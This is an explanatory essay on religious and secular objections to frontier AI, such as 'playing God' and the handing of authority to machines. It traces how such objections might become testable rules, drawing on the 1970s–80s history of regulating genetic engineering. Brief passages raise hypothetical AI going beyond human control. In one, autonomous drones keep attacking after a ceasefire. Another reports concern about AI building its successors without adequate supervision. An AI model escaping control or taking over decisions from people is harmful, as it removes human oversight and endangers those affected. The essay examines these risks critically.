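# Religious and moral objections to frontier AI and their effect on governance

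## What does it mean to say that AI usurps a divine or human prerogative?

Some people object to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they believe it takes a power that belongs to God, or one that belongs to human beings and that nobody should seize or hand over. Unlike the more familiar worries about lost jobs or accidents, this objection would stand even if the technology worked well. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible Democratic candidate for US president in 2028, made a version of this objection in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Moore cited the Book of Genesis in an interview on "The Axios Show." He interpreted it to mean that God gave dominion over the world to human beings, "not to robots, not to agents." Agents here are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their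 own.

In the first chapter of Genesis, God creates human beings in his own image and gives them rule over the fish, the birds and the other animals. Many Jews and Christians base human dignity on the belief, drawn from this passage, that only human beings bear God's image. Gov. Wes Moore used the passage partly to explain public feeling about AI. According to The Christian Post's *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'* (2026), he believes that many people dislike AI because it represents a loss of control over this God-given dominion. A survey could check whether people dislike AI for that reason, but it could not settle whether they are right.

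### The terms

A prerogative is a power that belongs by right to one holder, in this case God or human beings. Others may not take it, and the holder may not give it away. Someone usurps it by exercising it without that right. If only a king may pardon criminals, a minister who issues pardons usurps the king's prerogative, however wise the pardons are. Nor may a juror send a friend to vote in her place, even if the friend would reach a better verdict. Moore's remark combines a human prerogative with a divine one. Human beings hold their dominion over the Earth from God, so a person who passed it to machines would be like a tenant who sublets a house without asking the landlord.

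"Playing God" is the most common name for this charge. It means that people are taking a power or role that belongs to God, or that lies beyond what humans may or can properly control. In arguments over cloning and genetic engineering, most writers take the phrase as a warning not to interfere with God's creation or with nature. In *How to Play the “Playing God” Card*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi finds that reading too narrow. Mizrahi defines playing God as pretending to be as powerful, far-seeing and good as God is supposed to be, and so assuming that a new technology cannot get out of control, have unforeseen effects or be misused. Someone who makes the charge in this sense uses the concept of God as a standard that humans fall short of, but need not believe that God exists.

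Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a program that only plays chess, a single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build frontier models. This year's frontier model will be an ordinary one before long, so anyone who writes a rule about "frontier AI" has to say how the rule will keep up with newer models.

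Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability in almost all intellectual work. Some writers use a stricter definition. William Jones, in an essay first published on the website of the religious-liberty magazine *Liberty*, describes a system with greater abilities than all of humanity combined. Jones (2025) also argues in *God, Humanity and AI* that superhuman systems able to act on their own would by their nature be uncontrollable. A machine could outdo any single scientist and still fall short of the world's scientists working together, so two people who both want to forbid superintelligence may want to forbid different things. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent.

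### Four objections in the same words

People who say that AI usurps a prerogative may mean any of four things, and often mean more than one.

*Wrongful creation* is the objection that people are making a kind of being that only God should make. On this view, a company that set out to build a conscious artificial person would do wrong even if the person turned out happy and harmless. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel came close to this objection in October 2026, when he warned that AI-driven technology has revived an ancient human urge "to play God". But Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* also reports his view that AI cannot become conscious as humans are, and that God meant human beings from the beginning to make tools. If he is right on both points, engineers cannot create a rival to the human person, and any wrong must lie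 in the ambition or in what the tools do to their makers. Samuel gives some weight to the second possibility, saying that technology is in danger of ruling the people it was meant to serve.

In its strict form, this objection depends on belief in God, because without God there is no one whose exclusive right the engineers could violate. An unbeliever can still oppose making artificial minds, for instance because they might suffer. Good evidence that they would not suffer would answer that worry but not the religious objection.

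*Wrongful delegation* is the objection that people are giving machines decisions that only humans should make. An example would be a government letting an AI system decide how to divide the national income among its citizens. This objection is the core of Moore's remark, and in the same week the heads of AI companies were arguing about the issue with hardly any mention of God. Mills reported, citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, that some employees there think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of doing so argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less. They extend the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters, until refusing to hand over control begins to look irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta,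 answered that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the account of his views that same day, and Axios stood by its reporting. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that in his reply Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting an AI system finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. That distinction may mark where AI begins to usurp a human prerogative. He compared AI government to autocracy, arguing that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, speed would not justify giving up self-determination. This is a non-theological argument from prerogative, and it also shows why the self-driving car is a weak guide. Hardly anyone thinks that people must keep the power to steer a car for its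 own sake. Safety statistics can therefore settle whether AI should drive, but not who should make the laws, if part of the value of self-government lies in people doing the governing themselves.

The hard cases fall between driving and law-making, such as a judge's sentence, a doctor's decision to stop treatment or a bank's refusal of a loan. The principle that "only humans should decide" doesn't help determine which of these decisions to reserve for humans.

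*Wrongful authority* is the objection that a few people are imposing a change on everyone without any right to do so. Émile Torres makes it in political terms in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), writing that AI companies have decided on their own to deploy extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". Jones makes the same complaint from a religious position, writing that a handful of chief executives are accepting the risks "on our behalf". Moore partly shared it in his interview, where he linked Washington's inaction on AI to corruption and dark money, meaning political spending from undisclosed donors, as Curi (2026) reports in *The people who are supposed to be helping to protect us*. This democratic complaint doesn't require belief in God, though a believer may add that the executives have assumed a providence over the human race that is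 not theirs.

*Idolatry* is the objection that people are treating a made thing as divine. Jones gives the most literal example, the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who founded a "church of AI" to worship superintelligence. *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), a post on a Patheos religion blog, expresses a milder and broader fear that people will come to treat "the work of their hands as divine". It presents this as a greater worry than a machine rebellion. Some of the material for this objection comes from the industry itself. Mills reports that an old Anthropic product slide, made public through litigation, described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

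Idolatry in the full sense requires God, since the wrong is giving a machine the worship owed to him. But there is a closely related secular concern. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Repudiates Ascribing 'Religious Force' to AI* (2026), the head of OpenAI warned in October 2026 that giving AI religious authority, or surrendering human judgement to it, could create safety risks. An atheist can fully share that concern, because it is about people who stop checking a machine's answers.

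The quickest way to tell which objection someone is making is to ask what would satisfy them. A fair vote in favour of building superintelligence would largely answer the complaint about authority. It would not satisfy someone who thinks that only God may make such a being, and it would do little to satisfy someone who thinks that voters have no right to give up self-government. Putting a person back in charge of a decision answers the objection to delegation, but it would not stop anyone from worshipping AI.

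The phrase "AI usurps" also leaves unclear who does the usurping. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) quotes Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, who told his congregation that "AI wants to be God." Taken literally, that makes the machine the offender. In the four objections above, the offenders are people: those who build AI, those who hand over to it, those who impose it and those who worship it. The difference matters for law because governments regulate people and companies.

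### From an objection to a testable rule

A legislature that wants to act on one of these objections will need a testable rule, meaning one that names the forbidden or required act, a marker that an outsider can observe, the party bound, and the body that checks. For example, two police officers watching the same car may disagree about whether its driver obeyed a rule to "drive responsibly", but they have much less to disagree about when the rule is a speed limit of 50 km/h and they measure the car's speed with a radar gun.

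The act in that example is driving faster than 50 km/h on a particular stretch of road, and drivers know before they set out what they must avoid. The marker is the observable fact that decides whether someone has broken the rule, in this case the reading on the radar gun. A driver's attitude could not be the marker, because nobody else can see it. The party bound by the rule can be hard to identify. A speed camera photographs a number plate and may not show who was driving, so many countries make the car's owner either pay the fine or name the driver. This problem is worse with AI, because one company may train a model, a second may build a product on it and a third may use the product on the public. Finally, some body has to check compliance, because a speed limit is not enforced on a road where no police force ever measures speed.

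Narrowing turns a broad moral objection into one or more testable rules. Regulators have practical reasons to want this. Companies can plan around a limit they know in advance, and a regulator that fines a company must be able to show a court what the company did and why a competitor that acted differently was not fined. Narrowing also helps politically, because citizens with different beliefs about God can agree on a numerical limit. A believer may support a restriction on what machines decide out of reverence for Genesis, while an atheist may support the same restriction out of attachment to democracy. An inspector can enforce it without deciding which of them is right.

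In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills 2026), Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" "without actually doing anything different in their products". He is a competitor with his own reputation to defend, so the accusation should be discounted somewhat, but the underlying point is sound. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic can all endorse human control while they sell products that automate more and more work, because the phrase, unless it is narrowed, does not specify which products would violate it. Amodei's own wording is also vague. He wants AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and Castro reports his concern about AI helping to build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision, but an inspector sent to a laboratory to enforce this would still need to know what counts as adequate.

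A narrower version could, for example, bar a bank from refusing a loan on an AI system's assessment alone. A named employee would have to record a decision, with reasons, before the refusal went out, and the financial regulator would inspect the records each year. This hypothetical rule specifies the act, the marker, the party and the checking body, and a bank that broke it could not easily hide the violation.

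The bank might also keep the rule but defeat its purpose. An employee who approves four hundred machine-written refusals a day, each with machine-written reasons, leaves perfect records, but the people who objected to delegation wanted a human being to judge the case, not just sign the file. Speed limits have the same flaw. A driver who passes a school at 48 km/h in thick fog breaks no limit, which is one reason traffic law usually also includes a vaguer offence of careless driving.

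Narrowing an objection into a rule can lose more than accuracy. Someone who believes that only God may create a mind wants a prohibition, and a licence with safety conditions permits what they oppose. Even a rule they welcome may no longer include their reason for wanting it. Officials may then have only the rule's marker to follow when the technology changes, without knowing what it was meant to protect. Some harms also involve no act to forbid, because no one hands over a decision at a moment that an inspector could record. For example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run the world will be beyond their understanding.

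The four objections are therefore unlikely to be equally easy to narrow into law. The objection to delegation looks the easiest, because a legislature can list decisions and require a person to make them. The complaint about authority can become a demand for procedures, such as a licence or a vote before a company may proceed. For wrongful creation, lawmakers would need an observable sign that a system had become the forbidden kind of being, and people who disagree about what a mind is will disagree about the sign. Idolatry is the hardest, because worship is largely an inward attitude, which a state that protects religious freedom should not inspect. Jones makes a similar division, asking public policy for "some combination of licensing, safety standards, and liability" against the most severe harms and expecting a continual struggle in public ethics and private life even if governments provide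 all of it.

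## Is "playing God" an argument against a technology?

Many philosophers think the phrase "playing God" is not worth discussing. In *Playing God* (2022), the philosopher Massimiliano Simons collects their verdicts, which include "muddle-headed", "non-starter" and "a facile journalistic cliché". Some scientists have embraced the charge. James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, asked in 2003 who else was going to play God if scientists didn't. But people still make the charge against new technologies, and a US presidential commission thought it important enough to analyse in 1982. If there is no reason behind the charge, a legislature that turned it into a rule would be restricting people because of a slogan.

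### The consistency objection

Vaccines, surgery and sewers all interfere with nature, but hardly anyone accuses the people who provide them of playing God. Ben Bayer, a philosopher at the Ayn Rand Institute, points to this kind of inconsistency to defend AI in New Ideal's *If Creating AI Is ‘Playing God,’ Make the Most of It*. He writes that religious critics in the nineteenth century opposed anaesthesia because they took Genesis to mean that God had ordained women to suffer in childbirth. More recent critics have objected to in vitro fertilisation and genetic engineering as playing God. If playing God means using science to control nature and improve human life, Bayer sees no reason not to do it more often.

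Bayer was answering Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist, who had written that the people creating AI want, "possibly unconsciously, to be God". He replies that she has no real evidence about their unconscious desires. He accepts that people can cause disasters with forces they do not understand. Walter Freeman, for example, promoted the transorbital lobotomy, a brain operation, despite poor results, and hundreds of patients died unnecessarily. But in Bayer's view Freeman's fault was reckless ignorance, which anyone can condemn without mentioning God. Bayer had not softened by 2026, when he joined an Ayn Rand Institute podcast episode about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, titled "The Pope's Screed Against Human Intelligence".

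Bayer's history is less decisive than it looks because most of his examples are technologies that turned out well. Freeman also presented his operation as a medical advance, and at the time it was harder than it is now to distinguish him from the pioneers of anaesthesia.

The rest of the consistency objection is harder to answer, because the line between God's domain and ours seems to move whenever people learn to do something new. Critics call this the "God of the gaps" problem. If God's domain is whatever humans cannot understand or do, it shrinks with every discovery. Believers also disagree about what God reserves for himself. The Catholic theologian Brett Salkeld, whose first child was born by emergency caesarean, suggests in Our Sunday Visitor's *Technology results in ‘playing God’ if it denies reality* that such advances are better described as "playing humanity". He adds that many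 Catholics are surprised to learn that their Church does not condemn all gene therapy.

A version of the "playing God" charge therefore counts against a new technology only if it doesn't also condemn vaccines, and only if the reason behind it still holds once people get used to the technology.

### Pretending to have God's abilities

Moti Mizrahi's version, in which playing God means pretending to have God's power, foresight and goodness, is the most carefully worked out. He presents it as an argumentation scheme, a reusable pattern of reasoning that comes with questions for testing it. One of his own examples is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack:

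- Major premise: we should not play God.
- Minor premise: using autonomous weapons amounts to playing God.
- Conclusion: we should not use autonomous weapons.

The argument depends mostly on its minor premise, which Mizrahi tests with three critical questions. He doesn't answer them for autonomous weapons, but it isn't hard to suggest answers. The first is whether the technology could get out of human control. It could, if a group of drones lost contact with its commanders and kept attacking after a ceasefire. The second is whether it could have unforeseen consequences. Two armies' weapons might react to each other faster than any officer could follow and start a battle that nobody ordered. The third is whether people could misuse it. A dictator could use such weapons against a crowd that soldiers would refuse to shoot.

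Three yes answers make the argument strong on Mizrahi's scale, but he calls it defeasible, meaning that further evidence can outweigh it. Proof that autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do might do so. The answers also indicate what to fix. Engineers should work on safety if control is the only problem, and legislators should work on laws against abuse if the only problem is misuse.

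Mizrahi's three questions are too easy to answer yes to because they are about what a technology "could" do. A doctor who applied them to chloroform in 1850 would also have answered yes to all three, since it could kill a patient, have unknown effects, and help a criminal subdue a victim. Mizrahi would have people wait only until they better understand what could go wrong, but his scheme as written would still have delayed anaesthesia. It could pass the consistency test if the questions covered how likely and how serious each failure was, but then it would closely resemble ordinary risk assessment. The philosopher John Weckert has argued for this reason that the phrase "playing God" is redundant. Mizrahi replies that his scheme compares human beings with the concept of a perfect being and makes no causal prediction. The form is different, but all three questions are still about things going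 wrong.

The Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov also bases the charge of playing God on human limits, but he faults people for what they claim for themselves. *The Perils of Perfection* (Vukov 2023) describes playing God as "occupying a role we cannot fill" (quoted in Our Sunday Visitor). Vukov defends a view he calls "fallen dignity", which holds that all human beings have dignity and are also fallen. He intends it as a middle course between transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings without limit, and modern Luddites, who would throw the technology away.

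This version easily passes the consistency test, because a surgeon who performs a caesarean is not claiming to be the lord of life and death. Some AI developers do come close to such a claim. In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick quotes a founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, who told a reporter that AI "displaces God". But Vukov's definition is not an objection to any particular model, because one company could sell it as a fallible tool and another as a saviour.

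### A rule of thumb

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that much everyday morality consists of "moral heuristics", simple rules that usually work but sometimes misfire, as the rule against lying does when a lie would save someone's life. He counts "do not play God" among them. Psychologists have since measured people's aversion to playing God, and an article in the magazine Nautilus offers Sunstein's idea as one possible explanation of their findings.

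On this view, the rule misfired in the case of anaesthesia. The charge then gives people a reason to stop and look for a danger, such as a complicated system that nobody understands, but they should ignore the charge if they find none. A weakness of Sunstein's account is that, without an agreed standard of moral truth, it is hard to prove that a moral rule has misfired, and anyone can call an opponent's principle a heuristic. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, a reply to his paper, says that he seems at times to be inventing new heuristics, and gives this one as an example.

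### Lines that a society draws for itself

Simons thinks readings like Mizrahi's are incomplete. If the only problem were that humans lack God's abilities, a sufficiently wise and powerful humanity could do anything it liked, and many people who object to "playing God" would not accept that. It is also unclear how much wisdom or power would be enough.

Simons's alternative begins with questions that knowledge cannot settle but every society has to answer. Dying is gradual, and biologists cannot find a sharp boundary in it, yet doctors have to decide whether a patient is still a living person. Societies therefore draw what Simons calls symbolic distinctions, such as those between living and dead, person and thing, or natural and artificial. These are conventions, but people argue about them less if they seem to come from a source beyond human choice, which religion has traditionally supplied.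 In this sense, scientists play God when they take over drawing these distinctions without the authority to get people to accept them.

A scientist may cross a line that people still recognize, or may blur it until it no longer guides anyone. A company that gave a chatbot a seat on its board would cross the line between persons and things. If most people came to believe that they had duties to their chatbots, that line might disappear.

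On Simons's account, the boundary moves because conventions change and people get used to new ones. He compares the process to religious conversion, in which stories and experiences usually persuade people more than proofs do. He also argues against abolishing such distinctions as baseless, because a moral case against one of them will rest on others. For example, someone who attacks the line between nature and culture because it leads people to harm persons is relying on a distinction between persons and non-persons.

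That shows that a society needs some lines, but not that it should keep any particular one. People once thought God had fixed the ranks of lord and serf, for example. Simons explains why the charge has force better than he justifies it, so his version meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. The reason could fade as people got used to the technology, and he would have no grounds for calling that a loss.

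### Gifts and authors

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, looks for an objection that would hold even if a technology were safe and available to everyone. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), he considers genetic enhancement of muscles, memory and height, and argues that the deeper danger is "hyperagency", an ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our desires. He argues that people with this ambition lose sight of what he calls giftedness, the fact that our talents are not wholly our own doing. He thinks parents learn this best, because they cannot choose what their children will be like. In his view, parents who designed a child would damage their relationship with the child even if the child came to no harm.

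Sandel thinks there can be a gift without a giver. According to Commonweal, even an atheist can sensibly speak of a musician's gifts, meaning abilities that exceed our control. Sandel fears that people who lost this sense of giftedness would also lose humility and solidarity, and take on a crushing responsibility for how they and their children turn out. Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a discussion of his later book, illustrates the point with Down's syndrome. Where prenatal testing and abortion are legal, having a child with the condition is usually a choice, and other people may come to see the child's difficulties as somebody's responsibility instead of bad luck that everyone should help with.

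Sandel's answer to the consistency objection is that healing "does not desecrate nature but honors it", because it lets natural capacities flourish. This exempts vaccines and anaesthesia from his criticism, but the boundary between healing and enhancement is blurred. Sandel himself notes that US regulators approved growth hormone for healthy children whose projected adult height was in the lowest one per cent, under five feet three inches for boys, and asks why a slightly taller boy should not have it too. His argument is also hard to extend to AI. A language model does not change anyone's inherited talents, so only the complaint about mastery would apply, and a critic could make the same complaint about other technologies, such as dams.

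The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic design because of how it might affect the person designed. In a passage that Simons quotes, he argues that genetically programmed people might no longer see themselves as "the sole authors of their own life history", or as the equals by birth of earlier generations. Sandel rejects this kind of argument from autonomy because nobody chooses their own genes anyway, and because it does not explain our unease about adults who enhance themselves. His first reason works less well against the point about equality, because a designed child, unlike one who inherits a talent by chance, has to live with people who chose her traits for their own purposes.

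Habermas objects to designing another person's character, which a doctor who vaccinates a child does not do, so his version passes the consistency test. But it would apply to an AI system only if the system were a person, in which case its makers would have designed all of it.

### What believers think God reserves

Christians who accept the doctrine of co-creation hold that humans share, under God, in the work of creation and may responsibly change nature. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a document on AI, presents technology as one way people work with God at "perfecting the visible creation". The theologian Philip Hefner called human beings "created co-creators", and other theologians disagree about how much he meant by it. Molhoek (2022), in *The scope of human creative action*, contrasts a reading in which people are God's partners and make truly new things with one in which they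 are "sub-creators" who only rearrange what God has made. Ted Peters takes the second view and reserves creation from nothing for God.

If God reserves only the power to create from nothing, engineers cannot usurp it, because they need silicon, electricity and a great deal of human writing to build anything. The view that humans are God's partners in creation is no better a basis for a ban, although Hefner warns that human sin spoils everything we create and often leaves irreversible damage. Someone who believes that making an artificial mind is wrong in itself needs a more specific limit on what humans may create.

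Vukov and the theologian Charles Camosy defend a "playing God" argument, though not against AI. In a 2023 America Magazine article about human embryos made without sperm or egg, they concede that people make the charge too often but say it is apt here. Their definition of playing God includes overstepping into a sphere reserved for the divine, which goes further than the definition in Vukov's book. They argue that IVF and gene editing intervene in the process God created for procreation, while this technique could replace it. Since a kidney machine also replaces a natural process, the distinction depends on believing that God has a special purpose for procreation. People who believe this can apply the distinction consistently, but others have little reason to accept it. Camosy and Vukov also describe ordinary reproduction as procreation "with God", so the language of co-creation doesn't by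 itself determine the limits on what humans may do.

Joshua Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, asks how building artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and reason as broadly as people do, would affect arguments about God. Some believers hold that we owe God worship and obedience because he made us. By the same reasoning, the machine might owe worship to its engineers. If that seems absurd, it is some evidence that making a creature does not entitle its maker to worship. Similarly, if the engineers would have a duty to care for the machine's well-being, it becomes harder to explain why God lets people suffer, though if God has no such duty, perhaps the engineers have none either.

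Brecka leaves these questions open, and notes that humans, unlike God, are not perfectly good. That difference may be the believer's best argument, because engineers would not gain a right that rests on God's goodness just by making a mind. In the Hastings Center essay, Kaebnick applies a similar thought to the machine itself. He argues that nothing would become good merely because an AI chose it, so people would still have reason to regulate even a godlike one.

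### Which versions could become rules

Camosy and Vukov's limit is the easiest to turn into a testable rule. They want the law to forbid making a human embryo without sperm or egg, and an inspector could check a laboratory's records for the materials it used. Habermas's argument could support a similar ban on choosing a child's genetic traits, enforced through fertility clinics.

Sandel's argument can produce clear rules that miss his point. One of his examples is a Virginia clinic that sorted sperm by sex, but only for "family balancing". Couples with more sons than daughters could choose a girl, and nobody could choose the sex of a first child. Anyone could check that rule by counting the children, but parents could follow it and still have the desire for mastery that troubles him.

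Mizrahi's question about control is the most useful one for AI. A government could forbid its army to field an autonomous weapon until independent testers had shown that an operator could stop it within a fixed number of seconds. His question about unforeseen consequences cannot become a similar test, because nobody can test for a consequence nobody has thought of. The nearest substitute would be a waiting period or a small trial.

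Simons's account suits legislators, who often have to draw a sharp line where nature has none. A person's judgement does not suddenly change at eighteen, but the law needs an age of adulthood, and an official can check a birth certificate. A legislature wanting to preserve the line between persons and things could likewise require every chatbot to identify itself as a machine. Sunstein's rule of thumb gives legislators a reason to look for the danger behind the unease, but no marker that officials could check. Vukov's definition concerns a pretence, which an inspector cannot see, but a regulator could still require companies to produce evidence for what they claim their systems can do, as drug makers already must.

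## How did objections to genetic engineering become rules for gene therapy?

The first testable rules for genetic engineering came from biologists worried about their own experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to cut a stretch of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called gene splicing or recombinant DNA. One early plan was to put SV40, a virus that causes cancer in mice and hamsters, into a bacterium closely related to one that normally lives in people. Scientists in the field wondered whether such a bacterium could escape, multiply and start a cancer epidemic.

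### Rules for dangerous microbes

*Splicing Life* (1982), a report by the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, recounts how these scientists raised their concerns in letters to *Science* and *Nature*. In 1973 they asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and in 1974 they urged colleagues to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. In February 1975 the academy's committee organised a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, for 150 scientists, four lawyers and a large group of journalists. The participants proposed lifting this moratorium for most experiments, provided that laboratories took containment measures, with stricter measures for riskier experiments.

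The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, passed the proposal to its new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. In June 1976 the committee issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment. The lowest required little more than good laboratory practice, and the highest required a sealed facility with airlocks. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

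These guidelines had all four parts of a testable rule. They required specific precautions for each class of experiment, and an inspector could check whether a laboratory had the airlocks and the right strain of bacterium. They bound every researcher who received federal money, and NIH could take the money away. Private companies were free to ignore them, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that most had decided to comply. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, passed an ordinance that also bound companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, but Congress passed none. A history written for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission concludes that the country "stumbled into a process" that let research continue under public scrutiny and technical limits.

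Because the rules rested on a fear of disease, the committee could relax them as that fear faded. By 1982 nobody had found a physical injury caused by a gene-spliced organism, and for most experiments opponents now had to prove danger. That safety record would not have reassured anyone who thought scientists were usurping God's power. Some people had also worried from the start about what scientists would do if the experiments succeeded, a concern that airlocks could not address. When Harvard planned a recombinant DNA laboratory in 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, asked, "Is this the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream?"

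### The letter to President Carter

On 20 June 1980, days after the Supreme Court allowed patents on new forms of life, three religious leaders appealed to President Carter. They were Claire Randall of the mostly Protestant National Council of Churches, Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum of the Synagogue Council of America, and Bishop Thomas Kelly of the United States Catholic Conference. They warned of "a new era of fundamental danger" and wrote that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before".

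Despite that sentence, they objected mostly to wrongful authority. They asked who would control the experiments, who would benefit, and whether companies should decide how to use new organisms based on profit. Like some biologists, they also worried that nobody could recall a living thing once it had begun to reproduce. They wanted a broad range of people to advise the government, a revision of patent law, and international guidelines, but they did not ask for a ban.

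A government can grant a request for oversight more easily than a request for prohibition, and this request got results within months. In September 1980, at the urging of the president's science adviser, the commission decided to study genetic engineering in humans, a subject Congress had not assigned to it. Its staff found 15 federal agencies that were or might become involved in the field, but none responsible for examining it as a whole. The commissioners left laboratory accidents out of the study because other bodies were already dealing with them.

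### How the commission took the phrase apart

The commissioners asked the three religious organisations to appoint scholars who could explain any specifically theological grounds for concern. By the commission's account, these scholars thought that gene splicing raised questions of responsibility, but did not want it prohibited as a usurpation of powers that humans should not have. They described humans as in some sense co-creators with God, with a duty as well as a right to use their abilities for human benefit. The commissioners cited an article by one of their own members, Seymour Siegel of the Jewish Theological Seminary, as their source for this doctrine. Pope John Paul II had expressed similar views in October 1982, a month before the report came out. He approved of gene splicing meant to help people with chromosomal diseases, and condemned experimental manipulation of human embryos.

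The commissioners thought that when everyone else spoke of "playing God", they were at bottom expressing awe. Biologists were close to understanding how the machinery of life works, and had begun to treat human beings as sets of molecules that could be exchanged with those of other species. Copernicus and Darwin had also unsettled people's idea of their place in the world, but gene splicing gave scientists the power to act on what they discovered. The commissioners took this awe seriously, but did not count it as an objection to the research.

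Other people objected that scientists were interfering with nature. The commissioners replied that a doctor who prescribes glasses does that too. They added that in another sense nobody can interfere with nature, because everything people do, including gene splicing, obeys natural laws. Some religious thinkers would consider it arrogant to believe that humans could break those laws, since only God can perform miracles. A critic could still argue that gene splicing violates God's purposes for nature, but the commissioners wanted grounds for that judgement, and none of the appointed scholars had offered any from reason or revelation.

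The commissioners gave a similar answer to the complaint that scientists were creating new forms of life. They argued that crossing species could not be wrong in itself, since farmers had long crossed horses with asses to get mules, and tangerines with grapefruit to get tangelos. DNA also moves between species without human help. But they conceded that a mule is sterile, while a gene-spliced organism might reproduce and spread a mistake beyond anyone's control.

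The commissioners were most troubled by the idea of a part-human creature. People might breed such creatures as slaves, and the higher intelligence that made them useful would also make enslaving them worse. Given how humans have treated other animals, they wrote, "such concerns should not be dismissed as fanciful". They were unsure whether the wrong would lie in giving an animal some human characteristics or in denying a complete human life to a being that could have had one. They thought both possibilities deserved serious study, but did not expect anyone to be able to create such a hybrid in the foreseeable future.

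In the commission's view, the sound part of the warning against playing God was that people may lack the knowledge or wisdom to handle the consequences of what they do. Moti Mizrahi later read the phrase in a similar way, and both readings turn an objection about what people have a right to do into a question about risk. The commissioners could do this partly because of whom they had consulted. James Draper, the president of the Southern Baptist Convention, which did not belong to any of the three organisations, told a reporter in 1983 that gene engineering "is just an area man doesn't need to get into". An objection like Draper's does not depend on consequences. The commission had found that the scholars it consulted did not share this objection, but had not refuted it.

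The commissioners found no ground for calling any current or planned form of genetic engineering "intrinsically wrong or irreligious per se". But they singled out heritable changes for "especially close scrutiny" and were wary of attempts to enhance healthy people. Heritable changes, also called germline changes, pass to descendants, while somatic changes affect only the person treated. A doctor could make a germline change by altering a fertilised egg, since the new gene would then probably reach every cell, including the sperm or eggs. In mice, most such attempts failed, and the genes that did enter the DNA landed at random places.

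Another argument against treating embryos was that doctors would have treated some that did not need it. Many genetic diseases affect a child only if both parents pass on a defective gene. When each parent carries one copy, the chance of that is one in four. Doctors at the time could not safely test a fertilised egg first, so they would have treated, on average, three embryos unnecessarily for every one that needed it.

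The commission proposed either widening the NIH committee's remit or creating a new body of 11 to 15 people from outside the government, possibly with a majority of nonscientists. It did not propose a ban. The report was the basis for congressional hearings in November 1982. *Gene splicing*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, complained that witnesses at the hearings had discussed how to proceed but had hardly asked whether to.

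### The resolution of 1983

In June 1983 a much broader group of religious leaders asked Congress for a ban. Jeremy Rifkin, an author and campaigner against biotechnology, organised the coalition and wrote its resolution. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* lists among the signers Jerry Falwell, founder of the conservative Moral Majority, and Jim Wallis of the left-leaning magazine *Sojourners*. Bishop James Armstrong, president of the National Council of Churches, also signed.

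Accounts differ on how many people signed the resolution. Hilts's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (1983), in the Washington Post, reports about 75 signers and says the resolution sought to prohibit "all human gene engineering". Sitomer's *Clerics seek ban on gene testing* gives the number as more than 60. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Human Gene Therapy* (1984), a later background paper for Congress, reports 56 religious leaders and eight scientists and ethicists. Its total of 64 is probably the best figure, because it cites a printed list of the signatories.

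Both Sitomer and the Office of Technology Assessment quote the resolution's central demand, that nobody should try to "engineer specific genetic traits into the germline" of human beings. The resolution therefore covered germline changes, including those meant to prevent disease, but not somatic treatment.

The resolution's narrower scope also means that some signers' comments conflict with it less than Hilts suggested. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman said he would not object to work of direct benefit "to some living human being", which is consistent with a ban on germline changes because a somatic treatment helps a living patient. The comment by the Moral Majority's spokesman is harder to reconcile with the resolution. He accepted gene engineering for "the elimination of Tay Sachs disease", and eliminating an inherited disease might well require germline changes.

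Rifkin based his case on a slippery slope. If doctors altered genes to cure diabetes and sickle cell anaemia, he asked, why would they stop before short sight, colour blindness and left-handedness? With a ban on all germline changes, nobody would have to decide which traits count as diseases. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate in biology, replied that the signers seemed willing to condemn future children to "torture, deformity and idiocy", although on technical grounds he agreed with much of their case. Alexander Capron, the commission's former executive director, accused them of lumping imminent treatments together with distant ones.

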